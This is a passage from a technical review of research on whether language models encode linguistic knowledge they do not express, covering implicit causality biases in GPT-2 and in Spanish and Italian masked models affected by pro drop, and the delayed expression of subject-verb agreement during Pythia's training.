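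GPT-2 XL's pronoun predictions are the best evidence that it had learned the difference between the verbs. They changed with the verb in the same way as people's, whatever the gender of the pronoun. This result doesn't depend on interpreting hidden states.

The absence of an effect on relative clauses is less certain, because the researchers could have missed a small one. Their *was/were* sentences came from only 12 pairs of verbs, and they used a strict threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.005). GPT-2 XL favoured high attachment in 23% of sentences with object-biased verbs and 9% of the others, a difference in the same direction as in people.

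The hidden-state comparison is also weaker evidence than a probe with controls. In *admired the agent of the rockers who*, both *agent* and *who* come after *admired*, so the verb can affect both hidden states even if the model doesn't link the relative clause to the agent. Similarity is computed over the whole hidden state, but only one direction in the last hidden state affects the choice between *was* and *were*. Even for pronouns, the similarity results didn't match TransformerXL's predictions. Subject-biased verbs changed its predictions, while object-biased verbs changed its hidden states. The comparison suggests that the models encoded something about the verb's bias, but not necessarily in a form that could guide attachment.

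### Absent from which behaviour?

Someone who tested GPT-2 XL only on relative clauses would have concluded that it had not learned implicit causality. Researchers who claim that a model's behaviour does not show some knowledge therefore have to specify which behaviour they tested.

People continue *Mary fascinated Peter* with something about Mary after *because*, but with something about Peter after *and so*. *Admired* reverses this pattern. In *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs*, Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues (2025) had ten models continue German sentences of this kind. Nine distinguished verbs like *fascinated* from verbs like *admired* after *and so*, but only the largest German-only model, with 6.4 billion parameters, also distinguished them after *because*.

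The form of the question also affects the results. In *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked chat models which person a story would mention next. Llama 3.1 8B showed the human pattern when it had to answer yes or no to whether the next sentence would begin with the subject, but showed the reverse pattern when it had to choose between subject and object.

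### A missing connection or suppression

GPT-2 XL may never have learned to connect the verb's bias to relative clauses. Pronouns after *because* are easier, since *because* already signals an explanation and the model only has to predict who it will be about. After *who*, the model also has to predict that an explanation is likely and that a relative clause might provide it. A model could handle the pronouns well without making these further predictions. In the German experiments, none of the ten models showed the human preference for following these verbs with an explanation when no connective signaled one.

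Davis and van Schijndel suggest a simpler explanation, that the models had not learned to attach relative clauses to nouns at all, so the main verb had no attachment to influence. In the earlier layers of both attention-based models, the hidden state at the relative clause's verb (*was* or *were*) was more similar to the noun the verb agreed with. By the final layers, TransformerXL's was more similar to the nearer noun even when the verb didn't agree with it, and GPT-2 XL's was no more similar to one noun than to the other.

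The other possibility is suppression, in which a strong preference for the nearest noun outweighs the verb's bias. Davis and van Schijndel also write that such a preference dominates the models' hidden states and behaviour. In the simplest version, the two influences add in the log ratio log [p(high) / p(low)], where p(high) and p(low) are the probabilities of the verb forms that agree with the higher and the lower noun. The model can then favour the lower noun after both *detests* and *babysits*, but the ratio will be higher after *detests*. If the connection is missing, the ratio will be about the same after both.

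Surprisal is logarithmic, so the 2020 experiment could in principle have detected such a difference. It found no reliable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that the verb's influence is simply outweighed. The result doesn't rule out stronger suppression, in which later layers erase that influence before it reaches the output.

Fine-tuning could help separate these explanations. A researcher could fine-tune the model on sentences whose relative clauses attach high and whose main verbs have no causal bias. This would weaken the model's preference for the nearest noun without teaching it anything about *detest*. If the model then favoured high attachment more after *detest* than after *babysit*, it probably already connected causal bias to relative clauses, whereas equal rates after both verbs would suggest that it probably did not.

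### Newer models

Pan and Kehler (2025), in *Investigating the use of pragmatic inferences*, measured this log ratio directly on 60 pairs of sentences like those of Rohde and colleagues. They tested four Llama 3.2 models with one or three billion parameters. Implicit causality verbs raised the log ratio by 0.38 to 0.74, which multiplies the odds of high attachment by about 1.5 to 2.1. All four models still favoured the lower noun on average.

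This pattern is what we would expect if the verb's bias is simply outweighed. The bias affects the prediction, but usually too weakly to change which word is more probable. The 2020 finding therefore doesn't hold for language models in general, although the newer models still differ from people, who chose the two nouns about equally often after these verbs.

Pan and Kehler also tested the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and found no reliable effect. They investigated why in a companion study, *Do Large Language Models Recognize and Utilize Non-Mandated Pragmatic Enrichments?* They gave the models sentences such as *Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude* and measured the probability of the ending *and I don't know why*. This ending should be less probable if the relative clause has already supplied the reason, and it was for the Llama models but not for GPT-2.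 The small GPT-2 probably failed on attachment because it didn't make the causal inference at all. GPT-2 XL, which Pan and Kehler did not test, may be different.

GPT-4o comes closer to the gap reported in 2020. When asked whether a sentence explained why Melissa detested the children, it answered yes almost only when the relative clause gave a plausible reason. But the main verb did not reliably affect its choice between *is* and *are* after *the children of the musician who*. GPT-4 passed both tests. Neither model's probabilities were available, and a forced choice can hide a change too small to alter the answer, so GPT-4o's result is consistent with either a missing connection or suppression.

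Other cues to attachment also have limited influence. *Missing the cues* found that eight Claude and GPT models strongly preferred the nearer noun when no other cue determined the attachment. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) found that plausibility shifted models' attachment choices in Turkish only weakly or unstably, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

The evidence for pronouns is stronger in newer models, at least in those trained to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller chat model, both showed the bias in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023). In *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models*, Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, again in German, to find out whether size or training was responsible. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B showed a reliable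 difference between the verb classes after *because* only once they had been tuned. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, showed no difference either time, and the largest, Mistral 12B, already showed one before tuning.

The researchers describe the bias as dormant in the untuned models. That is plausible, because the two Llama models already distinguished the verb classes after *and so*. But the study didn't examine hidden states, and the tuned models also received an instruction to continue the sentence. Instruction tuning involves extensive further training, which could have taught the bias instead of bringing it out. Smaller, targeted fine-tuning is less likely to teach it, and Davis and van Schijndel tried this in 2021 on models of Spanish and Italian, where speakers often omit the pronoun.

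## Implicit causality masked by dropped subjects in Spanish and Italian

The Spanish sentence *Ana no vino porque estaba cansada* means "Ana didn't come because she was tired", but it has no word for *she*. Spanish speakers usually omit a subject pronoun when the verb's ending and the context make the subject clear, which linguists call pro drop. Italian speakers do the same, but English normally requires the pronoun.

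Pro drop complicates any test of implicit causality that relies on pronouns. After *The man admired the woman because*, an English model that has learned the bias should give *she* a high probability. A Spanish model could have learned the same bias and still give any pronoun there a low probability. Davis and van Schijndel (2021), in *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning*, argued that this was true of all but one of the Spanish and Italian models they tested, and that a little fine-tuning revealed the bias. Their study is the main evidence that one rule of a language can hide a model's knowledge of another. However, the figures in its appendix suggest that the Italian models already showed a weak bias before fine-tuning, and that pro drop only made it look weaker.

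### Nine models and a blank to fill

Davis and van Schijndel used nine masked models, each trained on a single language. The English models were BERT and RoBERTa, and the Chinese models were two of the same designs. The Spanish models were BETO, a version of BERT, and RuPERTa, a version of RoBERTa. The Italian models were Italian BERT and two relatives of RoBERTa, UmBERTo and GilBERTo. Training text ranged from 0.6 billion tokens for UmBERTo to about 30 billion for RoBERTa. The researchers also tried multilingual BERT, which was trained on about a hundred languages, but found no implicit causality bias in any of the four languages and set it aside.

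Experiments with people supplied the verbs, about 300 for English, 61 for Spanish, 59 for Chinese and 40 for Italian. The researchers combined them with 14 pairs of nouns, such as *man* and *woman*, and used each noun as both subject and object. Masked models read the words on both sides of a blank, so the sentences also needed an ending that favoured neither person. A typical English item is *the man admired the woman because ___ was there*. BERT gives *she* a probability of 0.97 and *he* 0.01, as expected after an object-biased verb.

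In *NLP*, a talk on this work, van Schijndel (2022) gives the Spanish version as *el hombre admiró a la mujer porque ___ estaba allí*. The Italian items follow a different pattern, taken from the experiment with Italian speakers, as in *L'uomo lusinga la donna a causa del tipo di persona che ___ è* ("the man flatters the woman because of the kind of person that ___ is").

The table gives the average probabilities of the two pronouns. In a model with the bias, the first figure in each pair should be higher.

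| Model | Pronoun for the object, after object-biased / subject-biased verbs | Pronoun for the subject, after subject-biased / object-biased verbs |
|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 0.72 / 0.52 | 0.26 / 0.13 |
| English RoBERTa | 0.57 / 0.41 | 0.43 / 0.31 |
| Chinese BERT | 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.22 / 0.11 |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 0.40 / 0.33 | 0.12 / 0.06 |
| BETO (Spanish) | 0.53 / 0.46 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| RuPERTa (Spanish) | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
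| Italian BERT | 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.11 / 0.09 |
| UmBERTo (Italian) | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.009 |
| GilBERTo (Italian) | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.20 |

The English and Chinese models show the bias for both pronouns. The bias is nearly absent in the Spanish and Italian models. BETO shows it only for the object's pronoun, Italian BERT and GilBERTo show it reliably only for the subject's, and RuPERTa doesn't show it at all. UmBERTo shows it for both, but with differences of about one percentage point. People show the bias in all four languages, so these models seem to lack something that Spanish and Italian speakers have.

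The languages differ less sharply than this summary implies. BETO's difference for the object's pronoun is as large as Chinese RoBERTa's and larger than Chinese BERT's. Chinese speakers also often drop subjects, although discourse restricts this more than in Spanish or Italian. In the parsed collections that Davis and van Schijndel checked, pronouns made up 8% of the expressed subjects in Chinese, 2% in Spanish and 3% in Italian.

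### Competing constraints

Davis and van Schijndel explain the difference by borrowing from Optimality Theory, which the linguists Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky developed. In this theory, a grammar is a ranked list of constraints that can conflict. Speakers use the form that does best on the highest-ranked constraint, even if it violates lower ones. Languages with the same constraints can differ because they rank them differently.

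After *el hombre admiró a la mujer* ("the man admired the woman"), implicit causality favours a pronoun that refers to the woman, but pro drop penalises any subject pronoun.

| Continuation | Avoids a subject pronoun | Pronoun refers to the person the verb favours |
|---|---|---|
| *porque estaba allí* | yes | no pronoun |
| *porque ella estaba allí* ("she") | no | yes |
| *porque él estaba allí* ("he") | no | no |

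On this account, the Spanish and Italian models had learned both constraints but gave pro drop too much weight. A masked model has to fill the blank, so when pro drop makes the pronouns less likely, other words that fit, such as *siempre* ("always"), become more likely.

But the table also shows a problem, because *ella* and *él* violate the higher-ranked constraint equally, and in Optimality Theory a lower-ranked constraint decides between forms that tie on the higher ones. Pro drop should therefore make both pronouns improbable but leave *ella* more probable than *él*. The same is true if the constraints have strengths that add up, which is closer to how a neural network works and to how van Schijndel pictures them in the talk.

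### A toy model of the penalty

A small calculation shows what such a penalty does to the measurements. Suppose the model has only three options for the blank: *she*, *he*, and all other words treated as one. It gives *she* a score of 2 and the other two a score of 0. To get probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(*she*) = e² / (e² + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.79

p(*he*) = 1 / (e² + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.11

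The gap between the pronouns is about 0.68. Now let pro drop subtract 5 from the score of each pronoun, leaving *she* at −3 and *he* at −5:

p(*she*) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵ + 1) ≈ 0.047

p(*he*) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵ + 1) ≈ 0.006

The gap has fallen to about 0.04, but the log-odds, log [p(*she*) / p(*he*)], are 2 in both cases because the penalty cancels out. *She* is therefore still more than seven times as likely as *he*.

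Knowledge like this is not dormant, since anyone could find the preference in the output, even before fine-tuning, by dividing one probability by the other. Someone who compared only the raw probabilities would conclude that the preference had almost disappeared. If fine-tuning then removed the penalty, the gap would return to 0.68, and it would look as though hidden knowledge had surfaced.

Davis and van Schijndel compared raw probabilities. If pro drop hid the bias in a stronger sense, the relative preference between the two pronouns should also have been weak before fine-tuning and grown stronger afterwards.

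### Adding and removing pronouns

The researchers weakened pro drop by fine-tuning the Spanish and Italian models on sentences that violate it. They searched collections of parsed sentences for verbs without a subject and inserted a pronoun that matched the verb, alternating between masculine and feminine. *Llegó tarde* ("arrived late"), for example, would become *Él llegó tarde*. This gave them 4,000 Spanish sentences with 5,559 added pronouns and 3,798 Italian sentences with 4,608.

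For English and Chinese they did the opposite and deleted subject pronouns, 5,984 from 4,000 English sentences and 1,083 from 935 Chinese ones. They trained each model on its set of sentences three times, using the same fill-in-the-blank task as in its original training.

The sentences contained none of the verbs used in the test. As a baseline, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of each model on the same sentences without the changes. The table shows the results for Spanish and Italian. As before, the figure that should be higher comes first.

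| Model | Object's pronoun, unchanged sentences | Object's pronoun, pronouns added | Subject's pronoun, unchanged sentences | Subject's pronoun, pronouns added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETO | 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.13 / 0.16 |
| RuPERTa | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.29 |
| Italian BERT | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.26 |
| UmBERTo | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.28 / 0.19 |
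| GilBERTo | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.40 |

The unchanged sentences had little effect on the bias. With pronouns added, all three Italian models showed the bias for both pronouns, and the differences were several times larger. In Italian BERT, the verb changed the probability of each pronoun by six or seven percentage points, up from one or two.

The Spanish evidence is weaker. According to the paper's text, BETO gained the missing effect on the subject's pronoun. But the averages in the appendix show the opposite pattern, with 0.13 after subject-biased verbs and 0.16 after object-biased ones, while the sign of the confidence interval beside them matches the text. The two averages may have been swapped. Until someone checks, BETO's support for the hypothesis is doubtful.

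Fine-tuning RuPERTa raised the combined probability of its two pronouns from about 0.15 to 0.77, so it did weaken pro drop, but the choice between the pronouns still didn't depend on the verb. Davis and van Schijndel concluded that RuPERTa lacks knowledge of implicit causality, but called for further work. RuPERTa and BETO were trained on about the same amount of text, so that can't explain the difference between them.

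Deleting pronouns reduced the raw differences in English and Chinese, as the hypothesis predicts. In Chinese BERT, the difference for the object's pronoun disappeared, and the one for the subject's pronoun fell to 0.07, from 0.13 in a baseline fine-tuned on unchanged sentences. The researchers report that the effects in English were "severely diminished". This is true relative to the original models, but the effects were already smaller in the baseline. Compared with that baseline, English RoBERTa's difference for the object's pronoun fell only from 0.13 to 0.12, although the one for the subject's pronoun fell by half.

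### Checking the relative preference

The averages in the appendix make it possible to estimate the relative preference that the toy model calls for. Take the odds of the object's pronoun against the subject's pronoun after object-biased verbs, and divide them by the same odds after subject-biased verbs. For English BERT this gives

(0.72 / 0.13) ÷ (0.52 / 0.26) ≈ 2.8

So an object-biased verb makes the odds of the object's pronoun 2.8 times as high. A ratio of 1 would mean the verb has no effect on the choice. Any penalty that applies equally to both pronouns cancels out.

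| Model | Before fine-tuning | After unchanged sentences | After changed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | | *pronouns removed* |
| English BERT | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| English RoBERTa | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Chinese BERT | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| | | | *pronouns added* |
| BETO | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 or 1.3 |
| RuPERTa | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Italian BERT | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
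| UmBERTo | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| GilBERTo | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

These ratios are rough because they come from rounded averages, and a ratio of averages can differ from the average ratio across sentences. UmBERTo's first ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 4.2 because its probabilities were so small. BETO has two possible values, depending on the order of the contradictory averages. For English BERT, the appendix gives an average of 0.52 in all three conditions, which doesn't fit the confidence intervals. The second and third ratios for English BERT therefore use the averages that the intervals imply.

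Even so, the fine-tuning seems to have barely changed the models' relative preference between the two pronouns. In Italian BERT, the preference stayed weak, with the ratio going only from 1.35 to 1.38. The raw differences became several times larger as the combined probability of the two pronouns rose from 0.30 to almost 0.9. GilBERTo's ratio rose by no more than rounding could produce.

UmBERTo comes closest to the toy model. Before fine-tuning, it gave the two pronouns only about 7% of the probability, so the raw differences were tiny, but its relative preference was probably at least as strong as it was afterwards. Pro drop did hide the bias here, though only from a measure based on raw probabilities.

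Deleting pronouns in English and Chinese also left the verb's effect on the choice of pronoun largely intact, though the models gave pronouns less probability overall. So implicit causality and subject dropping did not seem to compete much over which pronoun to use.

This also means that pro drop can't fully explain why the Spanish and Italian models differ from the rest. Except in UmBERTo, the relative preference was weak from the start and stayed weak when pro drop no longer lowered the pronouns' probability. Among the original models, BETO and GilBERTo gave the two pronouns about half of the probability, much as the Chinese models did, but the choice between the pronouns depended far less on the verb.

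### Whether the fine-tuning taught the bias

The fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the models the implicit causality bias. The added sentences didn't contain the test verbs. The researchers also alternated the gender of the added pronouns without regard to who the sentence was about, so a model could not learn from them which person a pronoun should refer to. If anything, a model would learn from them that a pronoun's gender is unpredictable, which should weaken the bias. Van Schijndel similarly says in the talk that the training data concerned a different process from the one being tested.

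The baseline shows that exposure to the sentences alone doesn't produce the larger differences, and RuPERTa shows that adding pronouns doesn't produce them in every model. RuPERTa may have been too weak to learn from the sentences, but the ratios in the Italian models make it unlikely that the models learned the bias from them. A model that had just learned the bias should have a stronger relative preference afterwards, and Italian BERT didn't.

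The fine-tuning probably made an existing preference easier to see in the raw probabilities, rather than teaching the models the bias or activating it. Davis and van Schijndel were right that some of these models encoded more about implicit causality than the first results suggested, but most of that knowledge already showed in the output.

The paper also reports only one fine-tuned model per condition, so it's hard to tell how much the results would vary between runs. The researchers used no probes, but inferred what the models encoded from their behavior after fine-tuning and suggested probing as a next step. A probe could test whether RuPERTa encodes the bias at all. For Italian BERT, an intervention would be more useful. If the model uses an encoded verb bias, removing that information should lower its ratio from 1.35 to about 1.

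### Pro drop as an obstacle to learning

Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021) did probe a Spanish model in the same year and reached a different conclusion. In *John praised Mary because he?*, they compared models' verb preferences with people's. For each verb, they made 200 versions of a sentence with different names and counted how often the subject's pronoun was more probable than the object's. A penalty on both pronouns doesn't change this count.

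Across 100 Spanish verbs, the correlation between scores from a version of BETO and those from Spanish speakers was only 0.13, which was not statistically reliable. The correlation for German BERT was 0.54. The researchers then trained two kinds of probe to predict people's scores from the hidden state at each verb. The correlations were again close to zero for Spanish, at 0.09 and 0.12, and higher for German, at 0.26 and 0.47.

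Kementchedjhieva and colleagues suggest that pro drop makes implicit causality harder to learn. When a Spanish text explains why someone admired someone else, it often omits the pronoun that would link the explanation to one of them. A model trained on such text gets less evidence about which person each verb favours. On this view, pro drop affects what the model learns as well as what it outputs.

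The negative result from the probes is fairly weak evidence. The researchers had only 100 verbs and trained each probe on half of them, and the models could encode the bias at the blank instead of the verb. But the researchers' explanation predicts a weak relative preference both before and after pronouns are added. The averages show this pattern for BETO (on either reading) and GilBERTo, and to a lesser extent for Italian BERT. The explanation is also compatible with the masking account. A model could learn the bias poorly because it saw too few pronouns, and then give pronouns so little probability that the bias looks even weaker.

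A better test would avoid pronouns. People use a verb's implicit causality bias to work out who an omitted subject is, so the bias doesn't conflict with pro drop for them. The Italian participants whose judgments Davis and van Schijndel used had read sentences without the pronoun. In Spanish, the ending of an adjective can show which person the omitted subject refers to. After *El hombre admiró a la mujer porque era*, the adjective *generosa* ("generous") refers to the woman and *generoso* to the man. A researcher could compare the model's probabilities for the two adjectives without first weakening pro drop.

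Models can learn about omitted subjects from text. *Do language models make human-like predictions* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2022) tested 12 models on materials from five Italian experiments with dropped pronouns. Three of them, versions of the multilingual model XGLM with 2.9 to 7.5 billion parameters, matched people's behaviour in all five. It is less clear how well models know when to drop a pronoun. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) tested whether models understand sentences with dropped pronouns, but left to future work the question of when models drop pronouns in their own text.

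Later research on implicit causality has mostly concerned other languages. *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg, 2022) reproduced the English effect on pronouns. Kankowski and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 for their German benchmark and still described masking of the bias by another constraint as a hypothesis.

### Other competing preferences

Like pro drop, preferences for the most recent noun and for feminine pronouns can obscure implicit causality, according to van Schijndel's talk. In the 2021 results, even English BERT gives the object's pronoun twice the probability of the subject's after subject-biased verbs.

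Kementchedjhieva and colleagues corrected for such preferences without fine-tuning. They estimated how much a model favours each pronoun regardless of the verb, and subtracted that amount. For the medium-sized GPT-2, which almost always favoured the object, this raised the correlation with English speakers from 0.22 to 0.38.

The same study found a larger gap in the original GPT. Its predictions correlated with people's scores at only 0.23 after the correction, while the two probes reached 0.64 and 0.67. This is better evidence than the Spanish and Italian results that a model encodes more of the bias than it expresses, because it includes a measurement of the hidden states. However, the probes may have picked up aspects of a verb's meaning that correlate with the bias, and the researchers didn't test whether GPT uses the information. It is also unclear whether the preference for the object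 masks the bias, since subtracting it hardly changed GPT's correlation.

In multilingual models, the grammar of one language can influence another. *Multilingual BERT has an accent* (2022) found that multilingual BERT favoured Spanish sentences with a subject pronoun more than the Spanish-only BETO did, and Greek sentences with the subject before the verb more than a Greek-only model did. Both preferences resemble English, which may have more influence because the training data contains more of it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model also encodes the Spanish and Greek patterns that it underuses. Pro drop can't explain why multilingual BERT lacked the implicit causality bias, because in Davis and van Schijndel's English sentences the model gave the two pronouns 87% of the probability and the verb still made almost no difference.

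Weak results also occur in German, which normally requires subject pronouns. In *This isn't the bias you're looking for*, Zarrieß, Gröner and colleagues (2022) gave a German BERT and a German GPT-2 sentences with verbs like *annoy*, after which people overwhelmingly refer to the subject. With first names, BERT favoured the subject in only 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the subject's gender. With surnames, as in *Frau Müller*, it did so in 56% to 82%. The choice of names affected the results more than the difference between *annoy* and *fear*. Davis and van Schijndel balanced the genders of their nouns so that a general preference for *he* or *she* would not be mistaken for implicit causality. Their results may still not hold with other nouns, and in Italian BERT the difference to be explained was only one or two percentage points.

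## Subject-verb agreement that Pythia encodes before it can output it

In Spanish and Italian models, a preference for dropping pronouns can make a learned bias hard to see. A model can also fail to express a grammatical property when no other rule interferes, because training has not yet connected the property to the output. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found such a delay in Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released with copies saved throughout training. When the 6.9-billion-parameter version was 0.4% of the way through training, a probe could tell singular from plural subjects with 93% accuracy, but the model chose between *is* and *are* no better than chance.

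This is the most direct evidence that a language model can encode a grammatical property before expressing it. The paper also argues that such delays can arise because the model has to learn its readout too. For agreement, the evidence for that explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the delay.

### Earlier studies of models in training

For *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa and tested about 62 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They trained linear probes for properties such as parts of speech, and they used BLiMP to measure how often the model itself scored the grammatical sentence in a pair higher than the ungrammatical one. On average, the probes reached 97% of their best score after 20% of training, and BLiMP accuracy reached 97% of its best after 36%.

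The probes and BLiMP test different things, so those averages don't by themselves show that encoding comes before expression. On BLiMP's subject-verb agreement pairs, the model reached the 97% mark at least as early as the probes did. Other BLiMP phenomena took longer, which raised the average.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT three times from different random starting points. Each time, some parts of the attention mechanism abruptly came to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a noun and its adjective. This happened during a steep fall in the model's prediction error between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps (a step is one update of the parameters), and BLiMP accuracy began to rise shortly afterwards. When the researchers penalised this specialisation throughout training, the model never developed the more complex grammatical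 abilities.

So the internal structure seems to be necessary for the behaviour that follows it, but a model may need to learn many other things in between. Chen and colleagues also found signs that the structure competes with another useful strategy. When they penalised the structure for only the first 3,000 steps, the model improved for a while, apparently because the other strategy had time to develop. Neither study compared a probe with the model's own choices on the same sentences.

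### Two things that change at once

Pythia's readout multiplies the last hidden state by each word's row and adds no constant, so the choice between *are* and *is* depends only on

margin = h · (w(*are*) − w(*is*))

The model gives *are* a higher probability than *is* if the margin is positive, and a lower one if it is negative. Training changes both the hidden state h and the two rows.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and is (1, 3) for a plural subject and (−1, 3) for a singular one. A probe that checks the sign of the first number correctly identifies every subject as singular or plural. The model's own choice of verb depends on the difference between the readout rows for the singular and plural forms.

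| Readout difference | Margin for a plural subject | Margin for a singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6, so *are* | −0.1 + 1.5 = 1.4, so *are* |
| (1, 0.1) | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so *are* | −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, so *is* |

The model predicts *are* in both cases with the first readout, although its hidden states separate the two cases perfectly. With the second readout, it predicts the correct verb in each case.

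A change in the hidden states could have fixed the problem too. If the second number fell from 3 to 0.1, the first readout would give margins of 0.15 and −0.05, and both choices would be right. Someone who saw only the output would not know which of the two had changed. He and colleagues write the change in a word's score between two checkpoints as

Δscore = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout and the third from both changing together.

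### Agreement at step 512

To separate these contributions, He and colleagues took three measurements on the same prompts. *Availability* is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the subject's number from the last hidden state. *Native expression* is the share of prompts for which the model's own readout gives the correct verb a higher score than the wrong one. A *readout swap* takes the hidden states from one checkpoint and multiplies them by the readout from another. A swap leaves the hidden states unchanged, so any change in the answer must come from the readout.

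For example, at step 1,000 the one-billion-parameter Pythia gave *is* a higher probability than *are* after *The keys to the cabinet*. Combining the same hidden state with the readout from the end of training made *are* more probable than *is*.

The simplest test set has 320 prompts like this one, built from 20 nouns in the singular and plural and eight phrases such as *to the cabinet*. The noun in the phrase is always singular, so it can't be used to infer the subject's number. A second set of 2,000 prompts, such as *The judge by the street*, has more varied verbs and includes plural nouns in the phrase. The table also includes prompts with a relative clause, such as *The author that admires the senators*, and BLiMP prompts that test reflexive pronouns, such as *Katherine can't help herself* versus *Katherine can't help himself*. The column for other readouts gives the best result from any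 intermediate checkpoint.

| Model and prompts | Probe, untrained model | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, varied phrases | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 1B, simple | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1B, varied phrases | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
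| 1B, relative clause | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 6.9B, reflexives | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The agreement sets contain equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, so a model that always chooses the same verb scores 0.50, as in the two-number example.

Several checks support the probe results. He and colleagues tested each agreement probe on nouns that it had not seen in training. For the simple set, probes that received only a list of the words in the prompt, or random numbers in place of hidden states, scored near chance. Probe scores also need to be compared with those from the untrained model. On a different task, working out from a short story who receives an object, a probe scored 0.93 before the model was trained, so a high score later in training would have been little evidence that the model had learned the task.

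The delay did not occur with reflexives, where the probe and the model's own choices improved together. By step 2,000, the model's choices were slightly more accurate than the probe.

The delay was also short. By step 1,000, the one-billion-parameter model chose the right verb in 80% of the simple prompts. EleutherAI published no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the model could have started doing this at any point between them. Pythia trains on about two million tokens per step, so this interval is less than half a percent of training but covers about a billion tokens, several times the BabyLM challenge's upper limit of 100 million words.

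Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found the same order in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A probe for whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural improved fastest around training step 300. The model's accuracy on BLiMP agreement pairs rose fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

However, Wang and colleagues' probe can more easily score well by using a shortcut. They used sentences from Wikipedia in which one to four nouns between the subject and the verb have the opposite number from the subject. A classifier that saw only the last word before the verb scored 0.85, probably because a singular noun there usually means that the subject is plural. The probe had reached 0.93 by about step 1,000, but its earlier progress could have come from this shortcut. Wang and colleagues subtract the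 score of a control probe that memorises a random label for each last word, but that doesn't remove a real correlation between the last word and the verb. The true gap between when Pythia encodes agreement and when it can output it may therefore be shorter than the measured one.

### Whether the readout causes the delay

Pythia's readout changes a lot around the time agreement appears in the output. He and colleagues tracked every word's row in the readout across 32 checkpoints by fitting a dictionary, a set of shared directions that can be combined a few at a time to rebuild any row. In all three Pythia models they studied, the strengths and orientations of these directions changed together most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. They fitted 21 dictionaries with different settings and found this window in 20 of them. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from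 another developer, the largest change came at 1% to 3% of the first stage of training, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

The rows also become more informative in this period. In the smallest Pythia model in the study, He and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect from a word's row whether the word belonged to a category such as nouns for animals. All 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000. The readout keeps developing after that. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compared distances between word vectors in the largest Pythia model with linguistic classifications such as part of speech. The match was closest at around 15% of training.

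Timing alone can't show that the readout delayed correct agreement in the output. Swapping in later readouts tests this more directly, and the results for agreement are mostly negative. At step 512, the best intermediate readout scored 0.49 on the simple prompts. If an immature readout had been the only problem, one of the later readouts should have done better. The hidden states must also have had to change, at least for these readouts to work.

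There is independent evidence that they were changing. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied the middle layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia. The model's accuracy on BLiMP agreement pairs rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. The researchers split the hidden states into features and estimated how much each one contributed to choosing the correct verb. At one billion tokens, close to step 512, important features included detectors for particular word pieces, such as *-ans* in *vans*. By four billion tokens, there were features for whole groups of words, such as plural nouns for people.

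Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand and estimated their effects instead of removing each one, so the details are uncertain. But their results suggest that the way the model encoded number was still developing during the delay. New features continued to appear long after accuracy had levelled off.

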